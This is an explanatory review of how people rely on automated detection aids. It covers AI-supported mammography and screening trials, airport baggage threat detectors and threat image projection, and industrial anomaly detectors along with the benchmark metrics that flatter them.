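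When the boxes appeared together with the image, participants in the second experiment missed 6% of correctly marked cancers. Their overall miss rate was 29%, which implies that they missed at least 40% of the cancers with a misplaced box or no box. That figure would be about 64% if the overall rate counts every image equally instead of averaging the three types of cue. They missed cancers most often when there was no box. Boxes on healthy images also increased false alarms.

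Because every condition included the aid, these results do not show whether participants would have done better without it. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), Kunar and three co-authors made that comparison in 2017 and found that people missed more cancers when an aid marked the wrong place or nothing than when they never had an aid. Kunar and Watson also found that misplaced boxes can affect judgement as well as search. In an experiment that included benign masses, participants who noticed a cancer were more likely to call it benign if the box was somewhere else.

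### Searching before seeing the aid's output

Kunar compared showing the aid's boxes together with the image with two other arrangements. In the first experiment, participants searched the bare image and gave an answer before they could ask to see the aid's output. They asked on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Kunar attributes the lower false-alarm rate to participants not seeing many of the false boxes.

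In the second experiment, participants again answered first, but then always saw the aid's output and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, and raised no more false alarms. The improvement came from cancers with a misplaced box. Answering first made no reliable difference to cancers without a box, and participants missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11%, up from 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. Kunar recommends this order for all clinics, and the US Food and Drug Administration already requires it.

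Some of the improvement may come from how the experiment counted hits. Participants reported whether there was a cancer but not where it was. Someone who overlooked a cancer, saw a box in the wrong place and changed the answer to "present" scored a hit without finding the cancer. Participants took about 1.3 seconds over the first answer and only 0.5 seconds over the second, which left little time to search again. Kunar suggests that participants trusted the aid to have found something they had missed, and proposes that future experiments ask people to click on the cancer.

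The best order also depends on how good the aid is. Searching first raised the miss rate by five percentage points for cancers the aid marked correctly and lowered it by more for the others. At these miss rates, the two orders would lead to equal numbers of misses if the aid correctly marked somewhere between 75% and 85% of cancers. With a better aid, showing the boxes at once would lead to fewer misses, unless readers trusted the aid more and missed more of the cancers it left unmarked.

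In a 2019 eye-tracking study, Du-Crow and colleagues found that people looked at less of the image in their first search when they knew the aid's output would follow than when they had no aid. Kunar's results suggest that searching first is still better than seeing the aid's boxes from the start, but not that it is better than careful unaided search.

### Text messages instead of marks

A bright box draws the eye away from the rest of the image, which might by itself explain the extra misses. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a line of text beside the image. In four experiments, a total of 152 participants each searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so it was right 67% of the time on both. The experiments differed in the message:

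| Experiment | Participants | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Cancer Present | none |
| 2 | 39 | Cancer Likely | none |
| 3 | 38 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | 36 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Across the four experiments, participants missed more cancers on images the aid had not flagged than on those it had, and raised more false alarms on healthy images that were flagged than on those that were not. Eye-catching marks therefore cannot be the only cause of over-reliance. The gap in misses was wider when every image carried a message than when only flagged images did, although both arrangements gave participants the same information, because a missing message always meant the aid had found nothing. Patterson and Kunar had predicted this difference because they expected an explicit "Cancer Absent" message to discourage a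 full search more than no message would.

Definite wording also widened the gap. But Experiment 1, which used definite messages on flagged images only, had the fewest misses overall, and its false alarms were no higher than in the other three experiments. Weakening people's trust in an aid does not necessarily reduce misses, because they may also dismiss its correct alerts.

In Experiment 2, contrary to the pattern, participants missed more cancers when the aid displayed "Cancer Likely" than when it displayed nothing. They may have doubted the vaguer wording, but the same wording did not have this effect in Experiment 4, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain the result. The result also weakens their conclusions about wording and about messages on every image. Experiment 2 combined vague wording with messages on only some images, so its result made both features look better at preventing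 over-reliance.

### Warnings that the aid makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to add, and Kunar and Watson tested them in three experiments with 40 participants each. Half the participants read about the aid's benefits and half about its drawbacks. In the first experiment, warning people that the aid was likely to make them miss a cancer if it was wrong had no measurable effect. In the second, one group was told that the aid's boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them, while the other was told to use them. The warned participants missed fewer cancers when the box was misplaced and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a box. They did no worse on correctly marked cancers.

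Half the images in those two experiments contained a target, but only 10% did in the third, which was the closest to real screening. The strong warning again reduced false alarms, but it did not significantly reduce misses, the more dangerous error. It may have made people doubt the boxes without making them search the rest of the image for longer.

It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the warning, because there was no neutral group and the encouraged participants may have relied on the aid more than usual. Even at a base rate of 50%, the evidence for fewer misses was weak, because the results were only about twice as likely if the warning had an effect as if it had none. Over-reliance shrank but did not disappear, even among people told to ignore the boxes, an instruction that a clinic that had paid for an aid would be unlikely to give its readers.

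### From students to radiologists

These experiments differed greatly from reading mammograms in a clinic. The participants, mostly students, saw one image at a time, could not compare it with earlier scans and often answered within two seconds. In Kunar's experiments, they searched for copies of just four masses. The aids falsely flagged 25% to 33% of healthy images. Cancers were also far more common than in North American screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the base rate at three or four per 1,000 women. In most of these experiments, the rate was 100 per 1,000 images.

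The lower base rate could make over-reliance worse. Kunar cites experiments from 2020 in which Drew and colleagues found that incorrect cues did more harm when targets were rare. But training and experience could reduce over-reliance. Kunar and Watson cite a study by Hupse and colleagues in which more experienced readers relied less on the aid's prompts.

Over-reliance probably does occur among professionals. Zheng and colleagues, also cited by Kunar and Watson, found that eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities in areas that the aid had not marked. Harder cases could partly explain this, but Alberdi and colleagues' comparison on the same cases, described earlier, also suggests over-reliance. These studies support the direction of the student results, but the students' miss rates cannot be applied to radiologists.

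### The Swedish trial

Despite these risks, AI improved screening in a large randomised trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They compared AI-supported reading with standard Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers and standard reading 73.8%, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*).

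The detection rates depend on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 appeared later, so screening found 80.5% of the total. Without AI, screening found 5.0 and another 1.76 appeared later, so it found about 74%. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval rates, which correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. This difference could be due to chance.

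Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think finding the additional cancers probably did help, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial and the student experiments can both be right because they measured different things. Gommers and colleagues compared all the cancers found under two ways of working, while the experiments compared cancers the aid marked with cancers it did not. The joint miss rate can fall even if readers miss more of the unmarked cancers, as in the earlier illustration. The trial did not test how the same readers would have judged the unmarked cancers without AI.

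Modern AI is also likely to be much more accurate than the aids in the experiments. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI system on past examinations. The system gave its highest risk score to 80% of the cancers and to about 9% of the examinations without cancer. Kunar's aid correctly marked 60% of cancers and put boxes on 25% of healthy images. Raising the share of cancers that an aid marks from 60% to 80% halves the number left unmarked, which readers might miss if they trust the aid. But the Norwegian system gave its highest score to only 40% of interval cancers, which human readers had not caught at screening.

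The Swedish programme also used AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate risk scores and two read those with high scores. The AI also supported the radiologists' decisions. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

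Sorting examinations this way changes the base rate that readers face. Suppose 1,000 examinations contain 8 cancers and the AI places 80% of the cancers in the riskiest tenth of examinations. About 6% of those 100 examinations would contain a cancer, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker there. The other 900 would contain fewer than two cancers, a base rate of about 0.2%. A single reader who knew that the AI had rated these examinations as safer would have little reason to expect a cancer, so over-reliance would be most likely to cause misses in this group.

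A Korean study is closer to the experiments because only one radiologist read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support raised detection in that study from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from radiologists while they read the mammograms, so they could not take the lack of an AI flag as reassurance. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist and the AI, working separately, found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

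## Airport baggage screeners and automated threat detection

Airport screeners, like readers of mammograms, search X-ray images for rare targets, but they have to decide quickly. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports allow at most 15 seconds per image. *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (Sigman, Spell and colleagues, 2020) notes that US checkpoints caught 4,432 firearms in 2019 among about a billion passengers. That is roughly one firearm per 225,000 passengers, and real bombs are rarer still.

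Automated detectors draw a red frame around anything suspicious. According to CASRA, a security research centre in Zurich, explosives detectors identify explosives by their material, while newer weapons detectors identify guns and knives by their shape. Most experiments with professional screeners concern explosives detectors. Huegli and colleagues report that explosives detectors meeting the EU standard that allows laptops to stay in bags have hit rates of 75% to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6% to 20%.

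In most countries, every bag the detector flags goes to a second screener, who tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. Some countries instead let the first screener study the image and dismiss the alert. This keeps queues short, but the screener may dismiss a correct alert.

### Staged threats and real luggage

Developers cannot collect enough real threats to train a detector, so they stage them. In *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019), Liang, Sigman and colleagues describe hiding guns, blades, blunt weapons and liquids in packed bags for a project funded by the US Transportation Security Administration. They made 3,480 firearm images with only 62 guns, about 56 per gun. To save time, they put one threat after another into the same bag and changed a few of the other contents, but the work still took more than 400 hours.

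The best model scored 0.96 for firearms and 0.82 for sharp objects, on a scale from 0 to 1 that summarises precision across hit rates. The test images came from the same staged collection as the training images, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model would detect an unfamiliar gun in a passenger's bag.

Images of real luggage are easy to collect, and almost none contain a threat, so developers could add them to the training data as harmless examples. When Sigman and colleagues did this, the detector raised no false alarms on real bags held back for testing. They took this as a warning, because every staged image contained a threat and every real one supposedly did not, so the network could succeed by recognising where an image came from. It could have used noise at the edges, traces of the laboratory scanner, or the way bags crowd together on a checkpoint belt. A detector that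 relied on such clues might ignore a real gun because the image came from a checkpoint.

As a remedy, Sigman and colleagues penalised the network for representing the harmless parts of staged images differently from real luggage. Detection improved on the staged images, but the researchers withheld the results for real bags on national security grounds.

Public datasets have other gaps. The SIXray collection has 1,059,231 scans, of which 8,929 (0.8%) contain prohibited items such as guns, knives and tools like wrenches and pliers, according to *Trainable Structure Tensors for Autonomous Baggage Threat Detection Under Extreme Occlusion* (2020). *STING-BEE* (2025) reports that existing datasets do not adequately represent home-made bombs, 3D-printed guns or the ways smugglers hide things, and that detectors perform poorly on images from other manufacturers' scanners.

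### What makes screeners act on an alert

An experiment described in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) separated the effect of the false-alarm rate from that of precision. Professional screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb recognisable. The researchers simulated three explosives detectors:

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Alerts followed |
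|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current machines | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Tuned to raise fewer alerts | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Typical, but active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

Precision predicted screeners' behaviour better than the false-alarm rate did. At a precision of 0.3, screeners followed about the same share of alerts whether the false-alarm rate was 20% or 5%. When the false-alarm rate was 5%, they followed more alerts at higher precision.

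These figures alone are not proof of a cry-wolf effect. A perfect screener would follow every true alert and no false ones, or 30% of alerts at a precision of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5. The screeners came close to both percentages. They also followed true alerts more often than false ones, so they were judging the images and not just guessing how often the detector was right.

The results for bare explosives are more worrying, because screeners dismissed about half of the 86% detector's true alerts on these targets. They did much better on complete bombs, finding 79% to 88% of them with every detector, even the one that flagged only 21%. Screeners evidently followed alerts when they could see the threat themselves, but often treated them as false when they could not.

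The chemical-plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, described earlier, gives cleaner evidence that precision matters, because its students could not judge the alarms for themselves. Screeners can quickly check an alert by looking at the image, but this check is reliable only if the threat is recognisable.

Precision is much lower at a checkpoint than in CASRA's experiment. The hit and false-alarm rates in the table imply that about 9% of the experimental images contained explosives. According to CASRA, 1% to 2% of images at real checkpoints do, and nearly all of these show simulated explosives used to test screeners. At that base rate, the 86% detector would have a precision of 4% to 8%. If screeners become more dismissive as precision falls, they probably dismiss more true alerts at work than they did in the experiment.

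### Bombs hidden in electronic devices

Huegli and colleagues (2022) made the threats harder to recognise by building them into laptops and other electrical goods. They analysed data from 98 professional screeners, who each judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. One group saw the electrical goods in separate trays without a detector, a second saw the same trays with a detector, and a third used the detector but saw the goods inside packed bags. The detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, so about a quarter of its alerts were correct.

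The first three rows below give the results for the groups with the detector. The last row gives the joint miss rate, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Measure | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alerts dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Bombs missed when the detector was silent | 60% | 82% |
| Joint miss rate | 47% | 61% |

The detector alone would have missed 25% of the bombs. Screeners found some of those, but they missed far more by dismissing correct alerts. If the airport had opened every flagged bag, and the search had always found the bomb, the combined miss rate of screeners and detector would have been 15% for trays and about 21% for bags.

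Screeners with the detector still found more bombs in trays than the group without it, although they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The experiment had no unaided group for devices in bags, so it does not show how much the detector helped there.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses on unmarked bombs to over-reliance. Screeners had good reason to trust the absence of an alert, since only 4 of the 338 images without one contained a bomb. However, the study does not report how often the unaided group missed those same four bombs, so the 60% and 82% cannot be attributed to over-reliance alone.

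Screeners' trust in the detector, as reported on a 12-item questionnaire, had no significant correlation with how often they followed its alerts or accepted the absence of an alert. An airport therefore could not identify the screeners who dismiss too many alerts by asking them how much they trust the detector.

### Easier bombs and misplaced alerts

In a later experiment, screeners were much better at finding the bombs that the detector missed. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 bags. The detector again had a hit rate of 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Screeners found 90% to 93% of all bombs. Even if they found every bomb the detector marked, they must also have found at least 60% of the 25% it left unmarked.

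The bombs in this experiment were not built into electronic devices, so their parts were easier to recognise. Bombs were also more common, at 12% of images instead of about 4%, and 60% of alerts were true. Any of these differences could have helped the screeners. The results still suggest that screeners can make up for a detector's misses when they know what to look for and can see it.

The experiment mainly tested the effect of misplaced alerts. In one group, all the false alerts fell on harmless bags. In the second, they fell on bags that held a gun or knife outside the red frame, and the third group saw both kinds. The second and third groups missed more knives than the first, by about eight percentage points. There was no such clear pattern for guns, which are easier to recognise. A detector that looks only for explosives can therefore make screeners worse at finding other weapons. Opening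 every flagged bag would reduce this danger, because the second screener might find the knife while looking for a bomb.

An automated aid does not always help experienced screeners. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 screeners and 31 students with an aid for detecting guns and knives that was right 75% of the time. The aid improved the students' detection but not the screeners', even though the screeners agreed with it more often. The screeners may have used it to confirm what they had already seen, so a high rate of agreement can mean that an aid adds little.

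### Dismissing alerts or opening bags

Bombs are so rare that a screener who dismisses every alert might never let one through in a whole career. Opening flagged bags can still be worthwhile because missing a bomb would be so costly. Suppose that one bag in 100 million contains a bomb. An alert from the 2022 detector would raise the chance to about 8 in 100 million. If a search costs $5 and always finds the bomb, it is worthwhile whenever a missed bomb would cost more than about $60 million, which is less than the cost of destroying a full airliner.

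The screener's judgement of the image changes this calculation little when threats are hard to see. For devices in bags, screeners dismissed 54% of true alerts and 92% of false ones, so a dismissal lowered the odds of a bomb only to about 59% of their level after the alert. Because the alert had raised those odds more than eightfold, a bag that the detector flagged and the screener cleared was still almost five times as likely to contain a bomb as an average bag.

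*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that detection was better when flagged bags went straight to a search than when screeners could dismiss alerts or had no detector. False alarms rose slightly, but to a level that airports could manage.

Whether an airport can search every flagged bag depends on the false-alarm rate. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of bags, but cites simulations in which airports could search 5% without extra staff. Newer computed tomography scanners may bring false-alarm rates below 5%. CASRA recommends telling screeners to send on every flagged bag if precision is below 0.5. At a base rate of 1%, even a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a precision just under 0.5, so the advice would apply to practically every airport.

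Screeners would still need to inspect the bags that the detector does not flag. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares inspectors with a detection model on 33,819 images, using one expert's judgement as the standard. The model missed 3.9% of the bags that should have been stopped and flagged 19.7% of the harmless ones. The inspectors missed 9.7% and flagged 4.9%. Stopping every bag that either of them rejected would have caught everything the expert identified, but it would also have stopped 23% of harmless bags. Threats hidden well enough to escape both the model and the inspectors could also have escaped the expert.

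### Inserting artificial threats

Many airports try to counter the low-prevalence effect with threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%. Airports also use the results to monitor staff. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few artificial threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

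The artificial threats do not always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag.

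Screeners at that airport found 88% of projected threats. This probably overstates how well they would find real ones, since a projected gun that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe is easy to recognize as fake. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. The gap between the two figures shows that a good score on projected threats is weak evidence of safety, but it does not measure the effect of unrealistic images, because the figures come from different screeners and tests.

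### Which threats the insertions help people find

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether inserting extra targets helps people detect the other rare targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, and the students learned afterwards where it was. This raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. The students found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms.

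A second experiment used two targets, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The benefit was largest for a target that appeared in all of them. A target that appeared in none of them was no easier to find than before, even though students were searching for both letters and spent longer on displays without a target.

Eye tracking in a third experiment helps explain this. The extra displays contained one target four times as often as the other. Students first looked at shapes that resembled the more frequent target, but they did not inspect more shapes in total. In a fourth experiment, the frequently inserted target became easier to find even without feedback, although feedback improved accuracy overall.

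Frequent images of ordinary pistols may help airport screeners find pistols but not an unfamiliar kind of bomb. Automated detectors have a similar weakness if their training images lack that kind of bomb, so they may be most likely to miss the threats that screeners have practised least.

The letters somewhat exaggerate the problem, because T and O share no features, while different guns share some. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier work in which people looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help people find a rare gun. Threats may therefore need to resemble the inserted images only in general type. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of guns, knives and bombs would make people better at finding weapons in general.

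Chen and Howe's own experiments were less encouraging. They simulated breast screening with untrained volunteers and artificial images, and compared two arrangements. In double reading, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other arrangement, only one person did the first search of each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, people found more targets when the extra images were added but also raised more false alarms, and they were about equally good at telling targets from harmless images under both arrangements. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

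Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Inserted targets also had to make up for the loss of a second reader, which made the comparison demanding. At an airport, inserted targets would normally supplement a single screener's work, and a greater willingness to report threats could be worth some extra false alarms if the checkpoint has enough staff to search the bags.

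## Early equipment faults in industrial plants

A worn bearing in a wind turbine may run slightly hot for weeks before it fails. To give the operator time to order a part and book a crew, the detector has to find the fault early, when it has barely changed the readings.

### From a warm bearing to a repair

A fixed temperature limit catches a worn wind turbine bearing late, because the limit must be higher than the temperature healthy bearings reach when the turbine works hard. Engineers can instead train a model on normal data to predict how hot a healthy bearing would be at the current wind speed, power output and air temperature. The detector then compares the actual temperature with the prediction.

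In a hypothetical example, the difference between a bearing's measured and predicted temperatures has a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and the detector flags any reading more than 3°C above the prediction. It flags about 2% of readings from a healthy bearing, 25% if wear makes the bearing 2°C too hot, and 75% if wear makes it 4°C too hot.

One flagged reading is a poor reason to send a crew to an offshore turbine. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) uses a counter to turn flags into alerts. The counter rises by one for each flagged reading and falls by one for each unflagged reading, but never below zero. It triggers an alert when it reaches 72. The turbines in the study record a reading every ten minutes, so even an unbroken run of flags takes 12 hours to trigger an alert.

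With this counter, a bearing that stays 2°C too hot would almost never raise an alert, because three readings in four lower the count. The count climbs steadily only when the detector flags more than half the readings, which happens once the bearing is over 3°C too hot. If wear adds 0.1°C a day, the bearing reaches that point on day 30 and the alert comes around day 34. If the bearing would fail on day 60, the operator has 26 days to plan a repair. If wear is ten times as fast and the bearing fails on day 6, the operator has only about a day and a half. The counter delays alerts, but it prevents nearly all of those that scattered flags would cause on healthy turbines.

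The operator must then decide whether to inspect the turbine now or wait for the next scheduled visit. A breakdown can cost so much more than an inspection that even a low-precision alert is worth following up, but only if the inspector can recognise the wear that early. If not, the crew may record a correct alert as a false alarm.

### Start-ups, load changes and repairs

A model of normal behaviour must be trained on normal data, which is hard to identify. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), a study of energy losses in wind turbines, reports that researchers widely acknowledge this problem but rarely solve it. If the training data include weeks with a worn bearing, the model may treat the extra heat it produces as normal. If engineers remove everything unusual, they also remove healthy start-ups, and the detector may raise false alarms whenever the machine starts.

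Gück and colleagues used records of each turbine's operating state to decide which data to treat as normal. They kept readings from turbines that were running without restrictions or waiting to run, and excluded periods of reduced power, servicing and breakdown. For one wind farm they knew only when each fault occurred, so they also excluded the 14 days before and three days after. If a bearing had started to wear a month before it failed, about two weeks of abnormal readings would still have counted as normal.

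Another approach is to model each operating state separately. *Diagnostic Method for Hydropower Plant Condition-based Maintenance combining Autoencoder with Clustering Algorithms* (2025) first sorts readings into running and shutdown states, with a precision above 99%, and then trains an autoencoder on each group. This reduced the reconstruction error. However, readings taken during a start-up may not fit either model well, because the plant is changing from one state to the other.

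The detector can also allow for larger errors when conditions make them likely. For two of the three wind farms, Gück and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the autoencoder's usual error under current conditions. The detector flags a reading only if the actual error exceeds this prediction by a set margin. This should reduce false alarms during load changes, but it also makes faults that appear mainly during those changes harder to detect.

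Another problem is that repairs hide whether a fault would have led to failure. If a crew replaces the bearing in the example on day 40, nobody learns whether it would have failed on day 60 or run for another year. Routine replacement also prevents failures, so a well-maintained plant may have very few to use as training examples. Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen (2023) write in *A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk-Informed Anomaly Detection* that detectors without data on hazardous events raise many false alarms, but operators who disregard those alarms may miss the first signs of a real hazard.

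### Two tests with real sensor readings

Gück and colleagues published one of the most detailed public datasets for testing detectors on wind turbines. It contains 89 years of readings from 36 turbines on three wind farms, divided into 95 series. Of these, 44 include the lead-up to a fault and 51 show normal operation. Each series has a year of training data, followed by 4 to 98 days for testing.

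An autoencoder scored 0.66 out of 1 on the researchers' own measure, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. An isolation forest did no better than random guessing because it flagged too many normal readings. The measure, called CARE, is a weighted average of four scores:

| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well flagged readings match the period before a fault | 1 |
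| Earliness | How much of that period the detector flags, with less credit for later flags | 1 |
| Reliability | How well alerts separate series with faults from series without | 1 |
| Accuracy | Share of readings left unflagged in normal series | 2 |

A plant manager cannot tell from the score of 0.66 alone how many of the 44 faults the autoencoder missed or how many days of warning it gave. Gück and colleagues report that the autoencoder recognised normal operation very well but flagged relatively few of the abnormal readings. If its accuracy score was 0.95, for example, the other three scores averaged about 0.47.

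The earliness score gives full credit for flags in the first half of the period before a fault, then gradually less until the fault. A flag halfway through a 20-day period gets the same credit as one halfway through a two-day period, even though it gives ten days of warning instead of one. The start of each period is also partly a judgement, because nobody knows exactly when a part began to fail.

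Faults are also much more common in this dataset than on a working wind farm, where the same detector's precision would be much lower.

Nasim, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report higher figures from Idaho National Laboratory in *Statistical and Neural Network for Real Sensor-Data-Driven Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Applications*. They compared an autoencoder with a statistical model that separates readings into a trend, a repeating pattern and a remainder. The readings came from temperature sensors on a furnace in a nuclear testbed.

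| Model | Hit rate | Precision with start-up | Precision without start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 97% | 76% | 98.9% |
| Statistical model | 92% | 78.2% | 97.8% |

The furnace data had no labels, so the researchers created the anomalies themselves. They chose 1% of the readings at random, increased them by up to 30%, and labelled the larger jumps as anomalies. This gave 101 anomalies among 12,188 readings, so about 20 of the roughly 122 altered readings were apparently increased too little to be labelled. A sudden jump in a single reading resembles a sensor glitch more than a bearing that slowly heats up. The hit rates are therefore weak evidence of how well either model would detect an early fault.

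The false alarms came from real changes in the furnace. Start-up lasted 1.5 hours, less than 2% of the test, but including it lowered the autoencoder's precision from 98.9% to 76%. Nasim and colleagues were mainly interested in steady operation, but operators of a plant that frequently starts and stops would see these false alarms more often.

The researchers also combined the models so that a reading counted as an anomaly only if both flagged it. Given each model's hit rate, the combination must find between 89% and 92% of the inserted jumps, fewer than the autoencoder finds alone. It may not remove many false alarms either, since both models raised them during start-up.

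### How benchmarks flatter detectors

Many published comparisons of detectors use point adjustment, a scoring rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags at least one reading during a fault, the rule counts every reading in that fault as detected. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that the rule is based on the reasoning that an operator who receives one alert can examine the surrounding readings and find the whole fault.

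*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives the example of a fault that lasts seven time steps. A detector that flags only one step has a hit rate of 14%, but point adjustment raises it to 100%. The adjusted rate is 100% whether the detector flags the first three steps or three later ones, so it does not measure how early the warning comes.

Point adjustment can make random guesses score higher than a useful detector. Suppose a fault covers 100 of 1,000 readings. One detector flags 2% of all readings at random, while another flags 60 readings during the fault and 30 outside it. The table compares their F1 scores, calculated as 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

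| Detector | Fault readings counted as found | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unadjusted | 2 | 18 | 10% | 0.03 |
| Useful, unadjusted | 60 | 30 | 67% | 0.63 |
| Random, adjusted | 100 | 18 | 85% | 0.92 |
| Useful, adjusted | 100 | 30 | 77% | 0.87 |

Random flags at this rate would hit a 100-reading fault at least once about 87% of the time, but a ten-reading fault only 18% of the time, so long faults inflate the scores most.

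The same reversal happens with published methods. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues found that random scores beat leading detectors on most benchmark datasets with point adjustment but came last without it. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment also raises a real detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

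The reasoning behind point adjustment assumes that operators investigate every alert. In the table's example, the random detector's adjusted precision is 85%, but if each flag raised an alert, only two of the operator's 20 alerts would be real. An operator who behaved like the students in the chemical-plant experiment would probably ignore both.

Researchers have proposed stricter versions. One counts a fault as detected only if the detector flags it within the first few readings, and another only if it flags a minimum share of the fault's readings. The first is better suited to early faults because it gives no credit for late alerts.

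Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random guesses could also get high scores on the measures that have replaced point adjustment. The main test used 250 series with one anomaly each. A single random attempt scored within 10% of the best of six real detectors on at most 11% of the series, whichever measure Lyu used.

The results changed when Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, as a researcher might do by running a method many times and reporting only the top score. Random scores then came within 10% of the best real detector on 98% of series by affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly, and on 60% to 64% by measures based on ROC-AUC. They came that close on only 6% to 14% of series by most measures based on precision and by the version of point adjustment that requires a minimum share of an anomaly to be flagged.

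The difference arises because each series has only one anomaly. A random detector may give that anomaly high scores by chance, so ROC-AUC varies widely around 0.5 and the best of many attempts can be high. PR-AUC for random scores stays close to the base rate, typically 0.34%, so extra attempts raise it little. Lyu's six real detectors were established methods such as isolation forests, and random scores would be less likely to match a stronger detector. On one of the other benchmarks, taking the best of many attempts also inflated a precision-based measure.

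Even a sound measure can give misleading results on a poor dataset. Gück and colleagues list four common flaws: anomalies that are too easy to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and recordings that end when the machine fails. If recordings end at the failure, a detector could score well by flagging the last readings. Their own dataset includes varying amounts of data before and after each event, partly to prevent this.

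### Operators with a silent or mistaken aid

Psychologists in Berlin have studied how people respond when a diagnostic aid fails. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, a task designed to resemble control-room work. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm and named the cause. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent trends.

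Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed results from 23 engineering students who used a diagnostic aid. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, where it missed two of ten faults. In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. This fault was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only been warned and 18% of those who had seen misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% and 18% of the two groups overlooked it.

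Experiencing one miss therefore seems to have taught students what a warning had not. Each group had at most 12 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In a real plant, the first missed fault could cause an accident, so operators may need to practise with staged misses before they use a detector.
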